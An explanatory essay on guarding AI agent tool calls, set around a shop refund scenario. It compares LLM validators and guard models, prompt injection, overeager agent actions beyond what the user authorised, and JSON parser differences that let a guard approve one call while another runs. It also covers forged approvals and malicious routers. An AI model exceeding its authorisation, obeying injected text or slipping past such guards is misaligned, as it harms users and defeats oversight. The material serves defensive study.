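The smallest validators are classifiers trained on labelled examples. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's PromptGuard 2, which comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters. They take 19 and 92 milliseconds per text, respectively, on a data-centre chip. PromptGuard 2 checks user messages and tool results for explicit attempts to override a model's instructions. The first PromptGuard also looked for hijacked goals, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted.

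Larger guard models have billions of parameters and can judge a call in context. TS-Guard, by Mou and colleagues, has 7 billion. Zheng, Li and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter guard in *StepGuard* (2026) on matched examples with identical histories up to a chosen step. At that step, the agent takes a harmful action in one example and refuses or finds a safe alternative in the others. The training data also includes harmless tasks that use the same tools, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself.

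A prompted judge is a general-purpose model with written instructions and no special training. The last stage of MCP-Guard uses one. Its prompt contains a tool description and an instruction to answer only "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure".

Goal checks are narrower and test only whether the action serves the user's request. AlignmentCheck, another part of LlamaFirewall, receives the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and its latest action. It is prompted to pass any action related to the user's objective and, when in doubt, to assume that the action is fine.

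Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that combines a goal check with more than twenty rules about what to block. The classifier treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

### One verdict on call E

Suppose Ana wrote only that her lamp came with a cracked shade and that she wanted $20 back. The agent looked for her order but picked Ben's, and wrote call E with that order number.

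A validator that receives only the call finds a small refund with a plausible reason. Adding Ana's message doesn't help much, because she did ask for $20 for a cracked shade, and neither the message nor the call connects ord-2002 with Ben. The call would presumably pass under AlignmentCheck's instructions, since a refund is plainly related to her request. Auto mode's instructions might well lead the classifier to block the call, but they might also lead it to block the control, because Ana didn't name ord-1001 either.

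In a similar example from Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier has no information about who owns the job. It blocks the deletion because the agent guessed, so the user may have meant a different job and the chosen one could belong to somebody else. Blocking such guesses is sensible for a deletion, but a shop would frustrate many customers if it refused every refund for which the agent had looked up the order.

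The full history might contain an order record with Ben's name on it. The validator could then spot the mismatch if the record is genuine and the agent fetched it.

Suppose the shop's software gives the validator a line from its database showing that the customer is Ana and that ord-2002 belongs to someone else. The validator can then reject call E and accept the control without guessing. But the software can compare the two customer numbers itself, faster and without any risk of misreading. The validator is more useful for the parts of authorisation that no database records, such as whether Ana wanted her money back or a replacement lamp.

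### The case for a validator

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude had to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role that grants full administrative control. The classifier blocked the call. The choice was wrong only because the request was for read-only access. A schema would allow the role because it is a valid value, and a signature matching its name would also block every administrator who needs it.

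Validators also handle new wording better than patterns do. In MCP-Guard's tests, Xing and colleagues ran the patterns and the language models on the same data. GPT-4o-mini alone caught 97.0% of the attacks, while the pattern stage caught 38.9%. But GPT-4o-mini also flagged about 5.8% of the harmless items, roughly ten times as many as the pattern stage did.

There is some evidence that this extends to unfamiliar types of attack. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of StepGuard on only two sources of risk and tested it on sessions involving six others. It judged 74.9% of those sessions correctly, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight sources and 49.6% for the untrained model. A list of signatures for the first two sources would presumably have missed most attacks from the other six. However, the test used completed sessions, and judging a call before it runs may be harder.

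For many companies, the realistic alternative to an LLM validator is a person who clicks "approve", and people do this badly. For the August 2026 post, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

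Anthropic has a product to promote, and the testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. A developer guarding a real database might do better. Still, the gap is so large that I expect some of it to remain in real work, particularly since Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests.

### Error rates of the main systems

Meta released AlignmentCheck as an experimental feature in April 2025. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, it detected over 83% of hijacked agents on Meta's own set of 600 scenarios, half of which contained an injected instruction, with a false positive rate of 2.5%. The smallest Llama models produced many more false positives.

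Chennabasappa and colleagues also replayed recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as e-mail and banking while tool results contain injected instructions. The sessions came from ten older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. AlignmentCheck reduced the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 2.9%. The share of legitimate tasks that succeeded fell from 47.7% to 43.1%, so the check wrongly stopped about one in ten harmless sessions that would otherwise have worked. A live agent would probably lose fewer tasks if it may try again after a refusal, which an agent in a recording can't do.

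MCP-Guard passes items from pattern matching to a small trained classifier and then to a language model. On the 2025 test set, the first two stages missed 6.0% of attacks and flagged 2.7% of harmless items. With GPT-4o-mini as the third stage, the miss rate fell to 0.5%, but the false positive rate rose to 6.4%, even though Xing and colleagues present this stage as a way to reduce false positives. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Gemma 7B, used alone, flagged about 95% of the harmless items. The harmless items were all tool descriptions, so these rates may not carry over to refund calls.

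Auto mode's classifier works in the opposite direction. Fixed rules first let through tools that only read, along with edits inside the user's project. For everything else, a fast first stage answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. A second stage reasons about the calls that the first one flagged and can clear them. It never examines a call that the first stage passed, so it can only lower the false positive rate and raise the miss rate. Anthropic measured both effects in 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier:

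| Stage | Harmless staff calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that Claude takes to help the user but that goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic had only 52 real examples, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history.

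besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a harsher test, with 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how much an action could affect. Auto mode, again with Sonnet 4.6, let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones (19.8%). Some of the misses never reached the classifier because the fixed rules allowed them, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among the 160 actions of the kind the classifier checks. This account is second-hand and deserves some caution, but the miss rate depends heavily on which cases the tester chooses, so 17% should not be treated as a property of the classifier.

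### Guard models on the same tool calls

TS-Bench, which Mou and colleagues introduced in January 2026, allows a fairer comparison because every validator judges the same calls before they run. One part, from AgentDojo, has 868 safe and 352 unsafe calls. Another comes from AgentHarm, a benchmark where the users themselves ask for something harmful.

Content filters did poorly on the AgentDojo part. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which are trained to recognise harmful text, caught more than 80% of the harmful calls from AgentHarm but only 22% and 2%, respectively, of those from AgentDojo. An injected bank transfer contains no offensive language, so these filters have little to detect.

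In August 2026, Zheng and colleagues used the same two parts to test StepGuard and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They left out the calls that Mou and colleagues had labelled controversial, which leaves 206 safe and 210 unsafe calls from AgentHarm. They report accuracy and F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. For a set of *N* calls, these two numbers reveal the miss rate and the false positive rate:

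```text
errors = (1 − accuracy) · N
harmful calls caught = F1 · errors / (2 · (1 − F1))
```

On the AgentHarm part, GPT-5.4 had an accuracy of 68.8%, or about 130 errors in 416 calls. Its F1 of 76.4% implies that it caught all 210 harmful calls, so every error was a false alarm, and it flagged 63% of the safe calls. The table gives the approximate rates for both validators.

| Validator | AgentDojo calls missed | AgentDojo false positives | AgentHarm calls missed | AgentHarm false positives |
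|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | under 3% | 8% | 0% | 63% |
| StepGuard | under 3% | 5–6% | 21% | 31% |

The AgentDojo figures are more relevant to the shop, whose customers mostly want refunds and whose main worry is injected text. These figures are encouraging, especially for a model as small as StepGuard, but on 100 recorded sessions that people checked by hand, StepGuard missed 12% of the unsafe sessions and flagged 24% of the safe ones.

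Zheng and colleagues also put StepGuard in front of a working agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On AgentDojo, successful attacks fell from 25.1% to 1.2% with no loss of completed tasks. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, successful attacks fell only from 21.2% to 9.3%, and task completion fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. AgentDyn includes helpful third-party instructions, so a guard can't succeed by treating every outside instruction as an attack.

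### Delay, cost and repeated refusals

StepGuard took 0.60 seconds per call on AgentDojo, compared with 0.92 for TS-Guard. A typical task needed about four StepGuard checks, which added 2.5 seconds (7% of the total time) and 825 generated tokens. MCP-Guard with GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.51 seconds per item. Two AlignmentCheck verdicts in Meta's published logs took 0.86 and 1.49 seconds. Pattern matching is far faster, but Ana is unlikely to notice an extra half second before her refund.

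The delay matters more for a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls, so auto mode lets routine actions skip the classifier. The classifier's second stage also reuses most of the first stage's processed prompt. Since August 2026, Anthropic has not charged Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra tokens.

False alarms add up over a session. If a validator wrongly refuses a share *f* of harmless calls and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal in *n* calls is

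```text
1 − (1 − f)^n
```

If a validator wrongly refuses 0.4% of calls, as auto mode does, a session with 100 checked calls has a 33% chance of at least one wrong refusal. At 8%, the chance is 57% after only ten calls. Ending the session at the first refusal would therefore make even an accurate validator tiresome. Auto mode instead returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way, and hands over to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. As with signatures, most alarms will be false when attacks are rare, so it matters how much each one disrupts the session.

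### Text the attacker wrote

An LLM validator can itself be vulnerable to prompt injection. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge this risk for AlignmentCheck. They withhold tool results from it and suggest that developers scan its input with PromptGuard first. But AlignmentCheck still reads the agent's reasoning, which may repeat the injected text or argue for what the attacker proposed.

Auto mode also withholds the agent's reasoning from its classifier, which reads only the user's messages and the agent's calls. Anthropic compared this design with two alternatives. The classifier did worse on the overeager actions when it also received the agent's text and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that the longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. The classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the calls, but it also blocked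 things that users had plainly requested. The comparison supports the design for overeager agents but doesn't measure how well it protects against injection.

Withholding text from the validator can't remove everything an attacker wrote, because the validator still sees the call's arguments. If an attached document influenced `reason`, the validator will read that influenced text. The shop could hide `reason` from the validator and check that field with signatures, but then the validator couldn't detect when `reason` contains a complaint unrelated to a refund.

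Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But the average success rate against Claude without auto mode was only 0.09%, so the validator had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review mode. OpenAI has since updated that mode.

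### Facts the validator lacks

A red-team exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested whether the classifier would miss fewer attacks if it had more context. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

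This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, though Anthropic also added rules about handling data, so the facts may not explain the whole result. An attacker who knows the validator and adapts to it will probably still get through more often than ordinary test results suggest.

The facts need to come from a source the attacker can't write to. In the refund case, that means the shop's order database and login system. The agent's summary of an order record is less reliable, because the agent may have made the same mistake in the summary as in the call.

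### Changing verdicts

Language models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so a validator can pass a call on one run and fail the same call on the next. Xing and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves a fair amount of randomness. Zheng and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable token. They ran each test three times, and the standard deviation of the scores stayed below one percentage point.

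A guard's average scores can stay steady while its individual verdicts change. Zheng and colleagues also report flip rates, a measure of this instability, which were highest where a guard was least accurate. TS-Guard's flip rate was 8.6% on unsafe actions and 0.7% on safe ones. Instability is a problem if the agent can resubmit a refused call. If a harmful call has a 10% chance of passing each time, the chance that it passes at least once in three independent attempts is 27%. The guard can avoid this by storing its verdict and reusing it for identical calls, but a slightly reworded call would still get a new verdict.

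A fixed verdict format solves the smaller problem of other software misreading a long explanation. Auto mode's first stage, for example, produces a single token. But a forced yes or no hides uncertainty, much as a mask hides that a model would otherwise have refused. MCP-Guard therefore lets its judge answer "unsure", in which case it uses its trained classifier's score instead. If the verdict is missing or unreadable, the safe default for a tool that moves money is to refuse the call.

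### Long arguments and misleading views

A validator can more easily miss a harmful detail in a long or deeply nested argument. AlignmentCheck shortens the agent's history to a fixed length, and a validator that shortened arguments the same way could approve a call without reading all of it. Anthropic instructs its classifier to work out what a command would do, even if the agent puts the harmful part in a script and then runs it. There is little direct evidence on how well such instructions work. The shop's schema can reduce the problem, since a `reason` of at most 200 characters leaves little room to hide anything. The shop can also refuse any call too long for the validator to read in full.

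The validator may also read something other than what will run, because software builds the validator's prompt from the call, often after a parser has processed the call. If the parser has already dropped one copy of the repeated key in call C, the validator can't detect the repetition, and neither can a signature. Auto mode addresses a related problem by removing the agent's description of each command, so that a harmless description can't distract from a harmful command.

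Developers can also choose a validator from a different model family, in the hope that the same text won't mislead both models. The tests of auto mode and StepGuard provide little evidence on whether this works, because auto mode uses Claude to check Claude, and StepGuard and the agent it guarded are both Qwen models.

### The six calls

The table shows what a capable validator would probably do with the test calls if Ana's message didn't include an order number. These are expectations, not test results. In the last column, the validator also knows the tool's schema, which orders are Ana's, and that an outside company runs the refund tool.

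| Call | Call alone | With Ana's message | With trusted facts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | pass | pass, unless it rejects any order number the agent looked up | pass |
| A: amount of the wrong type | pass | pass | may notice the type |
| B: undeclared e-mail field | uncertain | uncertain | probably stop |
| C: `order_id` twice | stop only if it sees both copies | stop only if it sees both copies | stop only if it sees both copies |
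| D: code fragment in `reason` | probably stop | probably stop | probably stop |
| E: another customer's order | pass | pass, unless it rejects any order number the agent looked up | probably stop |
| F: JSON text in `reason` | uncertain | probably stop | probably stop |

The validator is most useful for call F, because a language model can read the 200 in the embedded JSON and compare it with the $20 Ana wanted. For calls A, B and C, a schema or a parser is more reliable and costs much less to run.

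A validator might also wrongly flag the control. Zheng and colleagues examined StepGuard's 307 false positives and found that 43.6% were legitimate uses of sensitive tools, and a tool that pays out money is among the most sensitive a shop has.

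## Making the checked call the one that runs

Every check described so far depends on the executor running the same call that the guard approved, or *g(b) = x(b)* in the earlier notation. Otherwise, a closed schema, a good set of signatures and an accurate validator all give correct verdicts on a call that never runs.

Call C tests the premise directly, because it gives Ana's order number and then Ben's under the same key. Suppose the guard looks up who owns the order and refuses refunds on other customers' orders. The result depends on which copy each component keeps:

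| Guard keeps | Executor keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| first | first | Ana's order is refunded, as approved |
| last | last | the guard refuses, because the order is Ben's |
| last | first | the guard refuses, although the executor would have refunded Ana's order |
| first | last | the guard approves Ana's order and the executor refunds Ben's |

Only the last combination is harmful, and it leaves a log entry that records a proper refund to Ana.

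In call F, every parser returns the same three arguments, but the bookkeeping script then parses the text inside `reason` again. The premise must therefore hold for every parse between the check and the payment, including parses by programs the guard's developer may not know about.

### Why JSON permits more than one reading

Bray's JSON standard recommends unique names within an object but doesn't require them. It requires parsers to accept any text that fits the grammar, yet it also notes that some parsers reject repeated names. It is therefore defensible for a JSON library to keep the first value, keep the last or return an error.

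The people who wrote the standards knew about this. In the blog post *JSON Lesson* (2013), Bray wrote that he had just learned that repeated keys were legal. Of the three definitions of JSON he compared, one didn't mention repeated keys, another recommended against them, and JavaScript's had later copies overwrite earlier ones. In the ES Discuss mailing-list thread *JSON Duplicate Keys* (2013), Douglas Crockford, who wrote the original internet specification of JSON, said that a ban would be ideal but was no longer possible. He suggested that parsers should reject repeated keys and that any parser that didn't must keep the last copy. Someone objected that keeping the last copy would let a later value overwrite another person's data. Bray's 2017 standard includes neither of Crockford's rules.

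*The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015) defines a stricter variant of JSON that forbids repeated names, including names that match only after escapes are decoded. A protocol for tool calls could require this variant.

Numbers cause a similar problem. Parsers can be expected to read integers up to 9,007,199,254,740,991 the same way, but many store larger ones approximately and lose the last digits. The shop avoids this by writing order numbers as strings, as I-JSON recommends for large integers.

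### Disagreements in released software

Most of the common JSON parsers keep the last copy of a repeated key. *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025), a review by the security company Trail of Bits, cites a test of 49 JSON parsers in which seven kept the first copy. None of the seven was the most popular parser in its language, but some are common alternatives.

Trail of Bits considers another habit of Go's standard parser more serious. The parser ignores capitalisation when it matches names, so if two names differ only in their capitals, it treats them as the same field and keeps whichever comes last. According to Go's documentation, the parser prefers an exact match, but it doesn't always do so. None of the default parsers that the company tested in other languages ignores capitalisation, so in a system that combines Go with another language, the two parsers will often read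 the same input differently. The company reports finding authentication bypasses of this kind in clients' systems, where one service decided whether a user could act and another carried out the action.

The official Go SDK for MCP had the same problem because it used the standard parser for protocol messages. A hostile client or server could capitalise a field name differently to get a message past a proxy that looked for the exact name, according to *GHSA-wvj2-96wp-fq3f* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws. The developers fixed this in version 1.3.1 by switching to another parser. MITRE's *CVE-2026-27896* (2026) shows that the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the flaw on the day it became public.

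Three weeks later, a second advisory, OSV's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* (2026), described a flaw in the new parser. The parser distinguished capital from lowercase letters, which removed one mismatch with other components, but it introduced another by ignoring a null character, which is normally invisible, at the end of a name. A message could therefore contain both the real name and a disguised copy, and the copy's value could replace the real one. Version 1.4.1 of the SDK contains a corrected parser.

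A May 2026 advisory described a worse case in Envoy AI Gateway, which routes MCP traffic. The gateway's parser also ignored capitalization. According to GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026), it could take the tool's name from a disguised field and then write a new message with that name in the proper field. GCVE's *GHSA-4GPH-2HHR-5MWG* (2026) includes a demonstration by Doyensec, the security firm that reported the flaw. A policy proxy in front of the gateway approved a harmless greeting tool and logged "ALLOWED". The gateway then rewrote the message, and the server ran a tool that the policy forbade. Version 0.6.0 fixes the flaw.

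The message that reached the server was valid and had no trace of the second name, so no server-side check could have noticed anything odd. Rewriting a call in a tidy form helps only if the same component also checks it. For gateways that only route traffic, GCVE recommends leaving the message alone unless a change is necessary.

### How many pairs of parsers disagree

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz measured this by giving eleven deployed parsers the same 22 inputs, byte for byte. The inputs contained names that were repeated, capitalised differently or disguised with a null character. In 43 of the 55 possible pairs of parsers, the two returned different values for the same field on at least one input.

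The 78% figure comes from inputs designed to provoke disagreement, and the eleven parsers include three configurations of one Python library and two versions of one Go library. It therefore doesn't estimate a typical shop's chance of being vulnerable. No pair of parsers disagreed on ordinary calls, and a disagreement matters only if the guard's decision depends on the affected field.

Two official MCP SDKs agreed on all 22 of these inputs. At least one SDK accepted another 22 inputs with unusual values, such as a number written as text, but the other SDK rejected 21 of them. Most of these inputs were very large integers, so the 21 disagreements amount to only a few distinct problems.

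To test whether a disagreement between the guard and the executor could cause real harm, the researchers used an airline task from τ-bench. A guard written in Go checked that the user owned the reservation, and an official MCP SDK executed the cancellation. Acting as a compromised gateway, the researchers sent a call with a disguised second copy of the reservation field. The guard approved the cancellation of the user's own reservation, but the SDK cancelled another passenger's and refunded $1,203. The log named only the user's reservation.

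An intermediary that can write the bytes of a call is a strong attacker, but the experiment's components are realistic. The products the researchers reported to their makers included three deployed ones whose check and action handle capital letters differently.

### What a model will copy

An attacker who can only write an e-mail or a web page has to get the model to produce the ambiguous call. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave ten models a document that asked for exact copies of several ambiguous forms. None of the models put a repeated key or a disguised name into the call itself.

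The evidence on repeated names comes from only three of the ten models. The other seven sit behind an API or router that parses or rewrites the call before anyone else sees it, which would hide a repeated name. The three visible models produced no repeated names in 195 trials, including 120 with wording that asked for both copies. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, and a more persistent attacker might find a prompt that produces one.

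Models behave differently when the JSON is inside a string. Asked to copy a settings object exactly into a text argument, they preserved a repeated key in 81 of 86 calls and a key repeated with different capitalization in 82 of 84. A Python guard and a Go executor then parsed the 82 strings from the second test. In every case, the guard read a harmless action and the executor read the attacker's.

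Call F is therefore a more realistic danger than call C for a shop whose attackers can only write to its customer-service agent. Parsing the inner text at the guard also isn't enough by itself, because the guard and the later program can parse that text differently too. The results come from replayed calls, and few tools in the researchers' survey accept JSON text in a string. But a developer can create the same problem by adding a script like the shop's, without changing the tool's schema.

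### Four ways to handle the call

The researchers built 7,412 inputs by combining changes to names, values and numbers, and sent them to a guard that keeps the first copy of a repeated key and an executor that keeps the last. They counted how often the executor ran the attacker's action:

| Defence | What the executor parses | Harmful actions run |
|---|---|---|
| None | the original bytes | 361 |
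| Strict validation against the schema | the original bytes | 352 |
| Guard parses once and forwards the original | the original bytes | 361 |
| Shared parse | the call that the guard approved | 0 |

About 95% of the inputs did no harm even without a defence, so the meaningful comparison is between 361 and zero. Strict validation stopped nine of the 361, because a validator checks the object its own parser returned, and most of those objects were valid. A guard that parsed the call once and forwarded the original bytes did not help, because the executor parsed them again in its own way.

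Another defence is for the guard to parse the call with two different parsers and reject it if they disagree. A smaller test compared a parser that keeps the first copy of a repeated key with one that keeps the last. This stopped every call with a repeated key but missed names disguised with a null character, because both parsers treated the disguised name as a separate field. Using the executor's own parser as the second parser caught those names. A developer using this defence has to know which parser the executor uses and update the guard whenever that parser changes. Neither comparison protects a filter on raw text, which can miss an escaped word that all the parsers decode the same way.

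### The shared parse

The defence that stopped all 7,412 inputs makes one parse serve both the guard and the executor. For the refund tool it would work like this:

1. A parser reads the original bytes once. It also parses the text in any argument that the shop has marked as containing JSON.
2. The software keeps only the fields in the approved schema, including inside nested objects, and fills in missing defaults.
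3. The guard checks the resulting object. A pattern filter, which needs text, searches a written-out version of that object.
4. If the guard and the tool run in the same program, the tool receives the object itself.
5. If they communicate over a network, the guard writes the object in canonical form, adds the call's unique ID and seals both.
6. The executor verifies the seal before it parses anything, and runs the call only under that ID.

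If the parser in step 1 keeps the first copy of the repeated key in call C, Ana's order is refunded. If it keeps the last, the guard checks Ben's order and blocks the refund. Ben's money is safe either way, but the shop should reject any call with a repeated key, since nobody can tell which order the writer meant. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend rejecting repeated keys, null characters in names, names that differ only in capitalization, and numbers that change when software writes them out again.

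Marking `reason` as JSON would be a mistake for call F, because a strict parser would reject the control's ordinary complaint, which isn't JSON. The shop should instead give the bookkeeping script a separate `notes` object with declared fields and stop the script from parsing `reason`. The string in F then has no effect on the payment.

Removing parts of the design in turn shows what each contributes:

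| Part removed | What got through |
|---|---|
| Dropping undeclared fields | 48 of the 7,412 inputs, on one executor |
| Dropping them inside nested objects | 48 nested inputs, on the same executor |
| Parsing marked JSON text | 100 to 148 inputs placed in a string, depending on the executor |
| The seal | all 14 repeated keys and escapes added in transit, on five of six executors |

Undeclared fields still matter when the guard writes out the call itself, because an undeclared field's name can be a disguised version of a declared one. The guard treats such a field as unknown and ignores it when making its decision. If the field stays in the call, an executor that matches names more loosely can still mistake it for the declared field.

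### Canonical form and the seal

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define a canonical form for JSON. It forbids repeated names, removes the spaces between elements, sorts the names and fixes a single way to write each number and string. The control becomes:

```json
{"amount":20,"order_id":"ord-1001","reason":"Lamp's shade arrived cracked; wants $20 back"}
```

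An amount of 20.0 would also come out as 20. The scheme leaves the contents of strings unchanged, so the inner JSON in call F keeps its spaces and its amount of 200. Canonical form standardizes the structure of the call but does not affect how programs later parse a string.

The benefit for security is easier to see in the notation. Let *o* be the object that the guard approves and *c(o)* its canonical text. The condition for a safe handover changes as follows:

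```text
Original bytes:   g(b) = x(b)    for every text b that an attacker can write
Canonical form:   x(c(o)) = o    for every object o that the guard can approve
```

When the guard sends the call in canonical form, the executor only has to parse plain, unambiguous text, which almost any parser can do correctly. Otherwise, the guard's parser and the executor's parser must give the same result for any text an attacker invents.

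The seal is a short code computed from the message with a secret key that the guard and the executor share. If anyone changes the message in transit, the code no longer matches. Without a canonical form, two programs could write the same object differently and compute different codes, so Rundgren and colleagues designed a canonicalization scheme. In their scheme, the receiver parses the message, checks it against I-JSON and the application's own rules, and then verifies the signature, which usually sits inside the object. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz instead have the executor verify the seal before parsing, so a forged message never reaches its parser. This works because the guard sends the canonical text itself, which the scheme allows.

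The seal has to include the call's ID because a model can request several calls at once. In one experiment, the guard approved a file read and refused a deletion, identifying the two calls by their position in the response, while the executor looked them up by ID. When IDs were swapped, missing, repeated or out of order, the refused deletion ran in 10 of 18 tests, but it never ran with the sealed design.

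### Limits of the evidence

The result of zero harmful actions comes from one preprint in which the researchers tested their own design. They tried six combinations of guard and executor, but wrote the guards' policies themselves and generated all the inputs for a single small tool. They have also withheld the names and test files of several components while the makers work on fixes, so nobody else can yet repeat the whole study.

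The explanation for the result is more convincing than the number. An executor that receives the object the guard checked doesn't parse the call again, so no attack can make it read the call differently from the guard. A team could confirm this on its own software with fairly little effort by sending call C through the system and comparing the approved order with the refunded one.

False alarms seem unlikely to be a problem. The shared parse blocked none of 1,120 harmless calls from commercial models, although those calls covered only four tools.

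The design has several stated gaps. It doesn't follow `oneOf` or `anyOf`, so tools that use them would need extra work. It doesn't check types either, so the shop still needs a validator for call A. It parses JSON text only in arguments that somebody has marked, and none of the surveyed schemas has such a mark.

The seal doesn't protect against anyone who holds the key. An attacker can also capture a sealed call and resend it unchanged before it expires, unless the executor keeps a record of the calls it has already run. A refund tool needs that record, because a repeated call would pay Ana her $20 twice.

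The shared parse guarantees only that the approved call runs. If the guard approves call E without checking who owns the order, the refund on Ben's order still goes through.

### Whether a model made the call

The guard applies the seal, so the seal can't show what happened to the call earlier. A router between the provider and the shop could have changed the call, or an attacker could have written it without any model.

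Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that, in the study of 428 routers mentioned earlier, one of 28 paid routers and eight of 400 free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls. The altered calls kept a valid format, so the receiving software accepted them. One router waited until it had handled 50 requests, and another targeted sessions in which tools ran without a person's approval, so a short trial would not have exposed either. According to Help Net Security, the client has no way to verify that the call it received is the one the model produced.

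A provider could sign the tool's name and arguments in canonical form. The signature would stay valid if a router changed the call's format, as long as the arguments stayed the same. Until providers do this, the practical protection is to connect to them directly or use a router that the company runs itself.

Attackers could also skip the model entirely. In August 2026, researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented flaws in agent software from Amazon Web Services, Google and Vercel, which The Hacker News (2026) describes. In each case, the software received data in the shape of a tool call or an approval and acted on it without establishing where it came from:

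- In Amazon's service, a logged-in user could put a tool call in the last message of a request, and the software ran it without consulting the model. Amazon now rejects such calls on the server.
- In Google's Agent Development Kit, someone who could add events to a session's history could forge a person's approval. The software now checks that the tool and arguments match the recorded call.
- In Vercel's packages for two coding agents, malicious code inside the agent's sandbox, an isolated environment, could pass as an approved helper program and call tools outside it. Vercel now requires a short-lived, single-use authorisation for the exact tool and input that the model requested.

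The attacks needed very different kinds of access, and the advisories contain no information on whether anyone used them before the fixes. In early August, Strands, Amazon's open-source agent library, still had a related shortcut. In its documentation, Amazon tells developers to build the message history themselves and not to accept it from callers.

These flaws bypass any safeguard that exists only in the model's instructions or runs only when the model responds. A guard directly in front of the tool would still check the forged call. It could reject call E on ownership, but it would probably approve a forged refund on Ana's own order if she had asked for one. Checking the call's origin therefore adds protection.

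The shop could use a provider's signature to verify which model wrote a call, but not whether Ana wanted it. A model that follows an injected instruction still writes the call itself, so the provider's signature would be valid.

### What to log and what to show an approver

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend logging what the executor received next to what the guard approved, because this kind of attack doesn't show up in a log of approved calls alone. For call C, the two entries would contain different order numbers.

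Such a comparison works best on canonical forms, since spacing and field order often change without effect. Even then, not every difference will be an attack. In a measurement the researchers cite, the software between model and shell altered 12% of exposed shell calls with no attacker involved. A log also reveals the problem only after the refund has gone out, so it is a stopgap until the shop adopts a shared parse.

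A team that has adopted this design should log the sealed call with its ID and the guard's verdict. It would be sensible to keep the original bytes too, at least for calls that lost a field during parsing, because the shared parse removes the evidence an investigator would want to see.

A person who approves calls is also a guard, and sees only one component's version of the call. Showing the raw text doesn't solve this, because people easily overlook a repeated key or an escaped letter in a line of JSON. Showing only the fields in the approved schema would hide any others, such as the added field that carried the user's data in the experiment with the fake file-reading tool.

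The approval window should therefore show the object that will run and list separately anything the software removed. For a refund, it should show the amount, the order and the name of the customer who owns the order, with the name taken from the shop's database. An approver who sees Ben's name in a conversation with Ana will notice the problem in call E much sooner than one who sees "ord-2002".

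The approval also has to apply only to the call the person saw. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz describe earlier attacks in which the pending call changed after the review, or an approval for one action covered another. An approval that refers only to a call's ID doesn't prevent this, because the arguments under that ID can change. Vercel now offers signed approvals, which developers have to turn on, and rechecks a tool's input before a paused call resumes. The shop could similarly seal the canonical call when the window opens and run only that text if the person clicks "approve".

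## Checking structured data that tools return

Sealing a call guarantees what the executor runs, but the tool's answer goes back to the model and can influence the next call. That answer may contain text from people the shop has no reason to trust.

Suppose the shop's agent looks up a delivery before it decides on a refund. A courier company runs the tool, `order_status`, which returns this result for Ana's lamp:

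```json
{
  "order_id": "ord-1001",
  "status": "delivered",
  "delivered_on": "2026-10-02",
  "note": "Left with neighbour at no. 12. Box was dented."
}
```

The courier's software sets the first three fields. The driver types the note, and the recipient can add to it in the courier's app. A customer who wants a refund for an undamaged lamp can therefore write text that the shop's agent will read.

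### What MCP requires of a result

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool can optionally publish an output schema alongside its input schema. If it does, the protocol requires the server's structured results to conform to that schema and recommends, but does not require, that clients check them. This check does little against a hostile server, because the server supplies both the schema and the results. It is more useful for catching faults in an honest server.

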